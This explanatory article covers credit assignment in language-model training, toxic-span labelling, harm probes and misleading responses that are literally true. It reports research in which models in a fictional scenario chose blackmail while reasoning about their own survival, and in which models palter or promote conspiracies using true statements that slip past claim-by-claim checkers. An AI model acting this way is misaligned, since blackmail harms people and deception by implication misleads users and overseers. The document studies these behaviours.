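# Assigning blame to individual tokens when only the complete response is harmful

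## How a judgement on a whole response becomes a penalty on its tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action in a sequence contributed to the final result. A language model's actions are the tokens it writes, which are words or parts of words, and the result is often a single judgement on the finished response, such as correct or incorrect, harmful or harmless. Training has to use that judgement to make particular tokens more or less likely. If the harm lies in one word, such as a slur, it is easy to decide what to penalise. The decision is harder when the response is harmful only as a whole, because any penalty must then fall on sentences that are harmless on their own.

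### One score, many tokens

A language model takes a prompt and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The part of the response written so far, read together with the prompt, is the prefix. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, then the probability of the whole response is a product of next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

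$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the usual arrangement, which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, set out before proposing a remedy, a separate reward model scores the response once, after the last token. Call that score $R$. The simplest way to learn from it is a method called REINFORCE, the starting point for policy gradients in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model writes a response, the judge scores it, and training moves $\theta$ a small distance in the direction

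$$R(x,y)\,\big(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T\big), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each gradient in the sum is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more probable after its prefix. Training moves the model in that direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Because the score only multiplies the gradients, training never differentiates through the judge. The judge can therefore be a person, a program or another model, and it doesn't need to give reasons.

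Suppose that after some prefix the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.2, "coffee" 0.5 and "water" 0.3. It writes "coffee", and the complete response later scores −1. The model computes these probabilities from raw numbers called logits. If training adjusted the logits directly, with a step size of 1, they would change by +0.2 for tea, −0.5 for coffee and +0.3 for water, and the new probabilities would be about 0.256, 0.318 and 0.425. The penalty would make tea and water more likely, even though nobody has judged a response that mentions them.

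In the formula, $R$ is outside the sum and has no index $t$, so a score of −1 gives every token the same coefficient of −1. This includes the greeting, the commas, the accurate definition in the second sentence and whatever the judge objected to. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts a typical reasoning response at anywhere from 500 tokens to more than 30,000, so one score can apply to tens of thousands of tokens.

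A common refinement subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, from the response's score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline. If four responses score 0, 0, 0 and −1, the average is −0.25. In the method's simplest form, every token of the bad response then receives −0.75 and every token of the other three receives +0.25. Subtracting the baseline makes training more stable, but, as Zhang points out, it doesn't distinguish between tokens within a response.

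### Outcome, process, value and advantage

One option is to collect more detailed judgements. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives each complete response one total score, from process supervision, which scores every intermediate step. It treats a preference between two complete responses as an extension of outcome supervision. In its formal version, the total is the sum of the step scores, and a step's score may depend on the prefix as well as the step. This matters for harm because the same sentence can then score 0 after one prefix and −1 after another.

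It is also possible to leave the judge alone and ask what the model would do next. The prefix value is the expected final score if the model continues from a given prefix $s$, and the advantage of a token $a$ is the change in that expectation when the model adds it:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad A(s,a) = V(s \oplus a) - V(s)$$

Here $\oplus$ means "followed by". Suppose harmful responses score −1 and all others 0, and that 30 in 100 continuations of a certain prefix are harmful. The prefix value is −0.30. If the model then writes a token after which 90 in 100 continuations are harmful, the value falls to −0.90 and the token's advantage is −0.60. These numbers depend on both the prefix and the model, so the same prefix would have a different value under a more cautious model.

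Advantages also show what the crude update does in the long run. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one whatever $\theta$ is, so the probability-weighted average of the gradients of their logarithms is zero. Subtracting from $R$ any quantity that does not depend on the next token therefore leaves the average update unchanged. If that quantity is $V(s)$, each token's gradient is multiplied, on average, by the token's advantage. An opening that does not change the odds of harm gets no net push. Bad responses push it down, but equally bad responses push the alternative openings down in the same proportion, so the effects cancel.

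The cancellation requires averaging over many responses sampled from the current model. It is far from complete in any one update, which is why Bista describes the full-return version of REINFORCE as unbiased but very noisy. Averaging also doesn't protect every harmless opening. If a polite first sentence makes a harmful ending more likely, its advantage is negative, and even a perfect average will lower its probability. This is a defect if the penalty is meant to mark bad text, but not if it is meant to steer the model away from openings that lead to bad text.

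### Harm that no single token carries

A response can be harmful without containing a harmful token, for example when steps that are harmless alone add up to dangerous instructions. *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, a consumer notice from the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes a milder case, in which someone takes a cough and flu medicine all day and reaches for headache tablets in the evening. Both may contain acetaminophen, as more than 600 medications do, and together they can exceed the daily maximum. If a response recommended both, each recommendation would be sensible on its own and only the combination would be harmful.

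KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, give a stricter account for privacy. Suppose someone confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. In their definition, each step must be lawful by itself and necessary to the result, and the chain as a whole must break the norms of the setting in which the information began. They distinguish this compositional harm from cumulative harm, where every step adds a small, visible risk that an inspector could catch. In compositional harm, an inspector who looks at one step is right to find nothing wrong. (The medicines lie somewhere near the border, since each dose does bring the patient closer to the limit.) Officials have long used the same idea. For example, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allowed them to classify a compilation of unclassified items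 if it revealed a sensitive connection that the individual items did not.

Images can also be harmful only in combination. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) studies sets of images that are toxic together although each image meets safety guidelines, so moderators who check one image at a time often miss them. For memes that annotators had marked as hateful, *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) collected "benign confounders", which are minimal replacements of the image or the text that make the meme harmless. If replacing either part removes the hate, neither part was hateful on its own. We can test text in the same way, by replacing one step and checking whether the verdict changes.

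The same words can be more or less harmful depending on their context. "He never saw it coming" is harmless after a question about a surprise party and less so after a threat. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tests classifiers on 60 pairs of dialogues with identical last utterances, in which only the earlier turns show whether the speaker is reporting a view or recruiting for it. Classifiers that read the full dialogue labelled both dialogues correctly in at most two of the 60 pairs, and they flagged between 55 and 72 per cent of the harmless dialogues. The test is exploratory and the researchers assigned the labels themselves, but the low scores suggest that the classifiers were reacting mainly to the last utterance. The relevant context may also include who the reader is. In two case studies in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), advice scored 5 out of 7 for safety when the rater knew nothing about the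 user, and 2 or 3 when the rater knew the user's circumstances.

The remaining form is implication, in which true statements suggest a false one. Asked whether a restaurant is clean, a model might reply that nobody fell ill there last night. Every token in that reply may well be true, but the reader will still conclude that people fell ill there on other nights. KC and colleagues describe a case that works the same way, except that the implied statement is true. A cancer survivor asks a chatbot to help with an insurance form, and national law lets the survivor keep the old diagnosis from insurers. The draft never mentions cancer, but it does mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk.

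A list of forbidden words would match nothing in any of the three forms, or would match the wrong words. To detect harm from combination, a judge has to consider the rest of the response. Harm from context requires considering the prompt and the user, and harm from implication requires considering what a reader is likely to believe.

### Which words are harmful, and which choice led to them

The words a reader would call harmful are easy to confuse with the choice by the model that made the harmful ending likely. A reader can find the harmful words by reading the response, but finding that choice requires restarting the model from different points in the response and counting how the continuations end.

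Most of the careful experiments concern mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a search for "pivotal tokens", after which the chance of a correct solution changes sharply. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 64 continuations from every position they evaluated. They counted a token as a cliff if the success rate fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. In one solution by the model Qwen3-4B, the rate dropped from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The visible mistake, a miscalculated value of 443, was at neither token, so marking it would not show where the solution began to fail. After that mistake, the model wrote "But wait", corrected itself and got the right answer.

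A further test shows that cliffs contribute to failure. Ko and colleagues restarted failed solutions either just before or just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of school problems, a single new attempt succeeded 60 per cent of the time when it started before the token and 23 per cent when it started after.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model may resort to blackmail. Some of the written reasoning includes lines about the model's own survival coming first. The researchers resampled each sentence 100 times and examined the runs in which its content never reappeared. Removing the lines about survival hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, although a reader would probably blame them. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

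However, a response may not have a single token that caused it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model a misleading hint on multiple-choice questions and studied reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They transplanted longer and longer stretches of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model usually became more likely to give the hinted answer gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A method that always assigns the blame to one token will be wrong in such cases.

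### The A-B-C example

A stripped-down case makes it possible to compare methods by their numbers. A response has up to three segments, A, B and C. Each is harmless alone, and so is any pair. The response scores −1 if all three appear and 0 otherwise. In the notation of Cao and colleagues, where $v(S)$ is the score of a response that keeps only the segments in $S$:

$$v(\{A,B,C\}) = -1, \qquad v(S) = 0 \text{ for every smaller } S$$

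For example, suppose A recommends a cold-and-flu drink, B recommends headache tablets and C recommends a night-time remedy, and each product supplies 1,500 milligrams of acetaminophen over the day. Any two supply 3,000 milligrams, which is below the FDA's adult maximum of 4,000, but all three together supply 4,500.

No fixed penalty per segment can reproduce these scores. A, B and C each score 0 alone, so their fixed penalties would all have to be 0, but the three together score −1. The blame for a segment therefore has to depend on what else is in the response. Removing any one of the three makes the response harmless, which is a reason to call each of them decisive. If the model writes them in order, the response is harmless until C, which is a reason to blame C. But if the model nearly always writes C after A and B, the harm was already likely before C, which is a reason to blame the earlier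 segments. Established rules for dividing the −1 weight these considerations differently and give different results. The basic policy-gradient update uses none of them and puts −1 on every token of all three segments.

### Penalties for the writer and scores for a watcher

So far the numbers have been token-level penalties, signals that lower the probability that the generating model will write a particular token at a particular place. Many systems attach numbers to tokens for another purpose. A guard model is a separate model that judges whether text is safe, and a streaming classifier does so while the response is still being written. In one common design the classifier outputs, at each position, a probability $q_t$ that the text is harmful. Its training compares that output with a label $z_t$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and reduces the loss

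$$-\sum_t \big[\, z_t \log q_t + (1 - z_t)\log(1 - q_t) \,\big]$$

Training the classifier on these labels doesn't change the model that writes the responses. If a harmless opening is labelled 1, the classifier learns to flag it, which causes a needless warning or an interrupted answer. Penalizing the same opening while training the writing model makes that model less likely to begin that way, possibly even in reply to innocent prompts.

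*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that a classifier gave the word "weapon" a harm score of 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening his knives "and other cooking weapons". This false alarm does not itself affect the model that writes about kitchens. The score would become a penalty only if someone used it as a negative reward in that model's training.

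Unlike a judge of finished text, a streaming classifier must score A and B before C exists. The correct score is 0 if it represents whether the text so far is harmful, but if it represents whether the response will probably end in harm, the correct score depends on how often the writer goes on to C.

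## Toxic Spans Detection: asking people which words make a comment toxic

One way to find out which words make a text harmful is to ask people to mark them. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, did this on a large scale for a competition at SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language software. Crowd workers highlighted the words that made online comments toxic, and 91 teams submitted systems that predicted the highlights. The comments were written by people, though later datasets such as FineHarm put similar labels on responses written by models. The highlights were not used to penalise any writer. The competition was an early and direct test of whether people, and then software, could trace a verdict on a whole text to particular words.

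### How the raters marked the comments

The data came from Civil Comments, a start-up whose users reviewed one another's comments on news sites until it closed in 2017. Earlier raters had judged about 30,000 of these comments toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. The organisers used 10,629 of them: 690 for trials, 7,939 for training and 2,000 for the final test.

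The new raters knew that a majority had already called each comment toxic. They were asked to highlight every sequence of words that made it toxic. If they thought the comment was not toxic, or that the whole comment should be highlighted, they were to tick a box and highlight nothing. The organisers hired seven raters per comment, but some comments had as few as two.

A majority vote then decided each character separately. If $h_r(i)$ is 1 when rater $r$ highlighted character $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $n$ raters saw the comment, the official set of toxic characters is

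$$G = \Big\{\, i : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} h_r(i) > \tfrac{1}{2} \Big\}$$

Most characters in a comment are unmarked, so two raters will agree about most of them by accident. The organisers therefore measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters each highlight 10 characters of a 100-character comment, and 6 of those characters are the same. They agree on 92 characters (6 marked by both and 86 by neither), but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. The raters in the competition agreed about this well, with an average kappa of 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and above 0.55 on later samples of up to 1,000.

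Raters disagreed about which words were toxic partly because they disagreed about whether the comment was toxic at all. In a follow-up study, *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), five raters judged each of 87 comments. All five found toxicity in only 31 comments, and a majority found it in 51. Kappa was 0.65 on the 31 comments and 0.48 on all 87.

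### Comments with no toxic span

This process left many comments with no characters labelled toxic, even though a majority of the original raters had called each one toxic. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Ranasinghe, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) reports 485 such comments among the 7,939 in the training set, or 6.1 per cent. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) gives the share in the test set as 19.7 per cent.

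The organisers suggested two reasons why a toxic comment can have an empty official answer. The first is that a comment may be toxic because of what it implies rather than any particular words. In an example from the 2022 study, someone is tired of "all these Portlanders" moving to California and ruining the culture. The second is the voting rule. Suppose one rater highlights "so tired", another "all these Portlanders" and a third "ruining the culture". All three found the comment toxic and marked where, but no character has two votes, so the official answer is empty.

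The boxes had a similar effect. A rater who blamed the whole comment contributed no highlighted characters, and neither did a rater who thought it harmless. The character labels therefore don't distinguish these answers, although the raw data do. The A-B-C response is harmful only when all three segments are present, so the most accurate answer available is to tick the box for the whole text. If every rater does that, $G$ is empty. If instead three of seven raters highlight only C, because the harm becomes complete there, two highlight all three segments and two tick the box, C has five votes and A and B have two each. The official label then puts all the blame on C, although only three raters did.

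Some of the comments with no span contain ordinary insults, so the 6.1 per cent figure does not measure how often toxicity is non-local. One of the organisers' examples calls somebody a "despicable piece of trash", and Ranasinghe and colleagues print another that calls a family "silver spoon parasites". Nor were the unmarked comments simply mild. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu, 2021) reports that only 17 of the 2,000 test comments had original toxicity scores below 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proportion of comments with no span also varies greatly between collections. In the larger 2022 release, part of which had been used in the competition, three raters judged each comment, and a character counted as toxic only if at least two of them highlighted it. About 5,000 of the 11,000 comments in that release had no toxic span.

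### How the measure scores an empty answer

The competition scored each comment by F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's highlighted characters that are correct) with recall (the share of the official characters that the system found). For a system's set $S$ and the official set $G$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

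In the test comment "Youre an idiot." the official span is "idiot", which has five characters. A system that highlights "an idiot" marks eight characters, including the space, so its precision is 5/8, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.77. Recall is undefined when $G$, the set of official toxic characters, is empty. In that case, the organisers gave a score of 1 if the system also highlighted nothing, and 0 if it highlighted anything. A system's final score was its average over all test comments, multiplied by 100.

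Because 19.7 per cent of the test answers are empty, this rule strongly affects scores. A system that always highlights something can score at most 80.3, while one that never highlights anything scores 19.7, which is above the organisers' random baseline of 12.22.

Most systems behaved like the one that always highlights something. They had learned to pick out the most negative words, and the organisers report that they did extremely badly on comments with no span. Paraschiv and colleagues report that their own system, which scored 65.73, highlighted something in 295 test comments where the official answer was empty, about three quarters of all such comments. Each scored zero, and together these zeros account for nearly 15 of the 34 points the system lost. They all count as errors, but where the official answer was empty only because the raters' votes had scattered, the system may have found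 a real insult.

### What the scores show about explicit insults

| Method | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Winning system | Highlighted spans | 70.83 |
| List of 119 words | Highlighted spans | 64.98 |
| SHAP applied to a whole-comment classifier | Verdicts on whole comments | 59.87 |
| Outside list of 2,989 abusive words | None of the task's data | 50.98 |
| Random characters | Nothing | 12.22 |

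The winning system and the shorter word list both came from Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*. The system combined three versions of BERT, a language model that reads a text in both directions, and kept a character if at least two of them had marked it. The list required only counting. For each word $w$ in the training comments, the team calculated

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ inside toxic spans}}{\text{all occurrences of } w}$$

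and put the word on the list if the score was above 0.5. The program then highlighted those 119 words wherever they appeared. It ignored context entirely, yet it finished less than six points behind the winner and had slightly higher precision (76.7 against 75.0).

The list did well because most of the official spans are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" alone occur hundreds of times. For explicit insults, blame can be assigned to individual words, and a dictionary will find most of them. But the list was fitted to one community's insults. A list that Schouten and colleagues built in the same way scored 59.8 on toxic comments like those it came from, but 24.6 on toxic posts from Twitter and Gab. On those posts, a ready-made list of abusive words scored 47.4, and a BERT model trained on the competition's data scored 42.7.

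The SHAP result is the most relevant to training, where usually only the complete response is labeled. A BERT classifier learned only to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, then divided the classifier's output among the words, and the system highlighted those whose share exceeded a threshold. The system scored within 11 points of the winner, although the classifier was trained without any highlighted spans.

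A classifier that is better at judging whole comments is not necessarily better at locating the toxic words, though. In 2022, Pavlopoulos and colleagues compared two classifiers, choosing the spans from each one's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word. BERT ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 96.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.9 per cent for an older type of network. At finding the toxic words, however, BERT scored 49.1 and the older network 57.7. Attention may be a poor guide to what BERT relies on, so the fault could lie in the method of explanation rather than in the classifier. Anyone who turns such scores into penalties would still have to check separately whether they pick out the right words.

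Doubtful labels make a difference of a few points hard to interpret. Schouten and colleagues examined a sample of errors on the competition's comments and found the official label doubtful in 23.5 per cent of them. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023), which scored about the same as the best earlier detector with a training method that takes less computation, reports similar cases among 100 supposed errors, including some where the system had found a toxic word that the raters' labels missed.

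None of these scores measures how well a system handles harm that comes from combining phrases. The correct answer is always a set of characters, which cannot show that two phrases are harmful only together. The scores also measure only overlap with the raters' highlights, not whether removing the highlighted words would change the verdict.

The competition also included no harmless comments, so a system was not penalised for treating "stupid" as toxic everywhere. Schouten and colleagues added harmless comments from the same source and found that a BERT model tuned to find toxic spans highlighted something in 49 per cent of them. The figure fell to about 5 per cent when a classifier first judged each whole comment and the system highlighted words only in those judged toxic.

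### Harmless words that often occur in toxic text

When a toxic comment has no toxic span, no particular word can be blamed for the harm. A word can also be blamed wrongly because it often appears near harmful words. Suppose the name of a religion occurs in 100 comments, 60 of which are toxic because of an insult elsewhere in the comment. A classifier trained only on labels for whole comments will learn that the name predicts toxicity, and may begin to treat the name itself as toxic.

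Dixon, Li and colleagues described this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). Words such as "gay" were disproportionately common in the toxic comments in their training data, so the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements that contained them. They added harmless text containing the same words to make the proportions more even. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They used an explanation method to estimate how much each group name contributed to the classifier's output, and penalised the classifier for relying on those names, which pushed it to learn from the surrounding words.

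Highlighted spans ought to help with this. In the example above, if raters mark only the insults, the formula of Zhu and colleagues gives the religion's name a score of 0 out of 100, which keeps it off the list. But raters do not always mark spans so carefully. Pavlopoulos and colleagues cite one team's finding that the competition's spans label racial and ethnic terms in biased ways, and that the models' pre-training data contain similar patterns. Schouten and colleagues found that trained models sometimes highlighted the target of an attack along with the attack, as with "republican" in a post telling republicans that they are not welcome. This accounted for at most 5.5 per cent of any method's errors.

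The same kind of error appears in classifiers that read a language model's internal state. The false alarm about the chef's "cooking weapons" comes from Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each category of harm, such as employment scams or data theft. A probe takes the list of numbers $x$ that the model computes at a token and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

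$$f_k(x) = \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers learned for category $k$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts in its category and ten harmless ones, using the model's state at every token. Nobody had marked which tokens were harmful, so the only label available for a token was its prompt's label.

The probes were correct on about 90 per cent of held-out examples, but the scores of individual words were much less reliable. "Illegal" scored 0.88 in a sentence about a documentary on Prohibition, "threat" scored 0.85 in a forecast of thunderstorms, and "confidential" scored 0.81 in a remark about a club's secret recipe. Shah and colleagues chose these sentences as notable failures, so we can't tell from them how often such errors occur.

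The same study ranked the words that the probes scored highest in 300 prompts from another dataset. At one layer of the model, "Talal", "Halifax" and "the" ranked near the top for the weapons category, with scores of 0.93 or 0.94. An association with violence might explain the score for "weapon" in a kitchen, but hardly the score for "the". Chance patterns in the sample are a more likely cause, since each probe was based on only ten harmful prompts.

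## Implied falsehoods: responses in which every statement is true

A response can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Psychologists use the term "paltering" for deliberately creating a false impression with true statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways language models deceive, has a broader category, pragmatic distortion, for technically true statements that mislead through implication, emphasis or selection. It lists omission, the failure to provide relevant true information, as a separate mechanism, and neither requires intent.

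Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Tarn Instruments, an invented maker of medical devices, and gets this reply:

> Engineers at Tarn found that the company's heart monitor gave wrong readings. Tarn raised £20 million from investors. Tarn's founder sold some of her shares. Tarn withdrew the monitor from sale.

A reader will probably conclude that Tarn knew about the fault and kept quiet while the company and its founder took investors' money, which would be fraud. In fact, the fundraising and the share sale took place in January, the engineers found the fault in June, and Tarn withdrew the monitor the next day. All four sentences are true, and none of them states the reader's false conclusion.

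### Checking a response claim by claim

The usual way to check a long answer is to divide it into small claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed their version of the method for biographies written by language models, where a single sentence often mixes true and false information. A person or a program first splits the response into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A checker then looks up each fact in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and marks it as supported or not. The score is the average of these marks:

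$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

$A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in the response $y$, $C$ is the source, and the bracket is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. In 2023, ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 atomic facts and a score of 58 per cent. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same steps and the assumption that every fact is equally important.

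Splitting a response into claims that each make sense on their own removes the connections between its sentences. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as a problem only if adding it would reverse the verdict on the claim. The Tarn claims pass this test. "Tarn's founder sold some of her shares" is true with or without the date of the sale.

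The formula then gives the Tarn response a perfect score of 4/4. All 24 orders of its four sentences get the same score, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. $A_y$ does not include facts that the response leaves out, and adding the date of the share sale would only change the score to 5/5. $A_y$ does not include the accusation of fraud either, because the response never states it. A splitter that also extracted implied claims would lower the score to 4/5, but it would have to predict what readers would conclude.

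Min and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They warned that the score may not suit human writing that deceives by implication, and that it does not measure how much a response leaves out. In their example, a short biography of Mary I of England calls her a queen and explains how she lost her place in the line of succession. Every fact in it may be correct, but it omits how she regained her place, which is what a reader most needs to know.

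### True facts about different people

Models can also produce such falsehoods by accident. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by about 4.6 people on average. For each name, they gave several models the five passages returned by a search and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth date with an American football figure's date of death. The claim-by-claim score was 100 per cent because Wikipedia supports both dates.

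Their repair groups the claims before checking them. All the claims that a reader would take to be about one person go into one group. The checker finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group and accepts only claims that this page supports. Three annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | Claims checked separately | Claims checked by group |
|---|---|---|
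| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu under the old method and lower under the new one. It was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, but text that read as one biography mixed facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually told the people apart and wrote a separate biography for each.

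Grouping also lets a checker mark particular words as wrong, though the choice can be arbitrary. The date of death is wrong if the checker matches the Hanley biography to the swimmer, and the birth date is wrong if it matches the biography to the footballer. Neither date is false by itself, and changing either could make the biography consistent.

The repair deals only with mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee give an example that it would miss, a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the connection between them is nonsense. That error can at least be blamed on the word "because", whereas the Tarn response suggests a connection without any such word.

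### True events in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from misleading stories in which every statement is true. In its example, Mike is violent, his relationship with Amy ends, and she later goes out with John. Putting the outing first makes it seem to have provoked the violence and shifts the blame to Amy.

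They began with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list by a controlled amount. The measure of shuffling is the share of all pairs of events that are in the wrong order:

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{pairs in reversed order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The Tarn response has four events and therefore six pairs. It puts the discovery of the fault before both the fundraising and the share sale, so two pairs are reversed and the measure is 0.33. Zheng and colleagues classify values from 0.30 to 0.40 as hard to detect and values from 0.05 to 0.15 as extremely hard, because text with fewer reversed pairs is closer to the truth.

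The language model then wrote the false story one event at a time, and was told that each new event happened after those already in the text. Some of these stories may therefore state a false sequence more plainly than the Tarn response does. Two annotators checked 200 of the stories. At each level of difficulty, the meaning had changed in at least 96 per cent of them, and the events themselves were intact in at least 98 per cent.

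An evaluator sees the source text and scores each version for accuracy. The results below are AUC values, the percentage chance that an evaluator scores a correct summary above a false one. Guessing would give 50.

| Evaluator | Unit that it checks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using gpt-4o-mini | Atomic facts | 50.5 |
| ROUGE-2 | Overlapping word pairs | 54.7 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6 |
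| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 63.5 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using gpt-4o-mini | Atomic facts and their order | 65.3 |

The same language model reached 64.2 when it read the whole text, but did no better than chance when it checked atomic facts. It did worst with the units that preserved the least structure, since even a single sentence may contain two events in a fixed order.

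DoveScore is the proposed repair. It separates events from descriptions, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts, because only events have an order. If $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of all claims that are events, the score is

$$\alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D, \qquad S_{EO} = 1 - \text{ShuffleD}$$

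where the program measures shuffling only among the events that it found to be true. For the Tarn response, $\alpha$ and $S_E$ are both 1, so the score is 0.67, compared with 1 for the same sentences in chronological order. In practice the gain over simply asking gpt-4o-mini about the whole text was one point, and on the hardest stories DoveScore managed only 57.9. Larger models might well do better on the whole text. No improvement in the model would rescue the plain average, however, because it discards the order before calculating anything.

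### Slant and omission

The order of facts can mislead even when a response leaves nothing out and nobody is trying to invent a story. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 models 160 decisions to summarise, each with three facts in favour and three against. Every model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to buy a financial product. Both kinds of summary included about 99 per cent of the facts, but the summaries written for a goal put favourable facts earlier. Among pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, the share with the favourable fact first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. All 12 models also shifted their wording towards the goal. If a summary describes a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900", an editor can delete "just", but deleting a word doesn't correct a misleading order.

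These measurements describe how the models presented the facts, not what readers came to believe. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured belief and found that GPT-4o still succeeded in promoting conspiracy theories when restricted to true claims. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human ratings made models palter more often and more harmfully. One possible reason is that a rater who checks each statement finds nothing to mark down.

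Omission is harder to detect than slant because the evidence is outside the response. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of an article that calls a drug effective in clinical trials but doesn't mention that the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was paid for by the manufacturer. In *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, models given only a claim and its context could often recover how readers were likely to interpret it. They were much less reliable at identifying how the claim misled, particularly when that depended on missing information. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a detector that compares an article with related sources and writes out the fact the article should have included. Because that fact is missing from the article, there is nothing in the article to highlight.

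### Insults that are never stated

An insult can also be implied. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) studied replies that express contempt or approve of harm through sarcasm, euphemism and similar devices, without abusive words. Human annotators labelled whole replies. Five existing classifiers missed between 58 and 97 per cent of the GPT-3.5-turbo replies that the annotators judged toxic. In an early experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo recognised only 69 per cent of its own implicitly toxic replies.

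The classifiers improved when trained on suitable examples. One small classifier, trained on an older collection of conversations, caught 36 per cent of the toxic replies by GPT-3.5-turbo. Wen and colleagues trained another of the same type on that collection plus 4,000 labelled replies, and it caught 82 per cent. The new examples came from the same models as the test replies, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to those models as well as something general about implied insults. Still, labels on complete replies were enough to produce this improvement, so no annotator had to decide which words made a reply insulting.

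### Training on claim-level scores

Developers have begun to use claim-by-claim checks to train models. The simplest reward is the share of claims in a response that are supported. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a model can raise this share by giving less detail. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), in a comparison of methods, describes a stricter reward that penalises a response for any factual inconsistency. This reward applies to the complete response, but it still depends on finding a factual error, and the Tarn response contains none.

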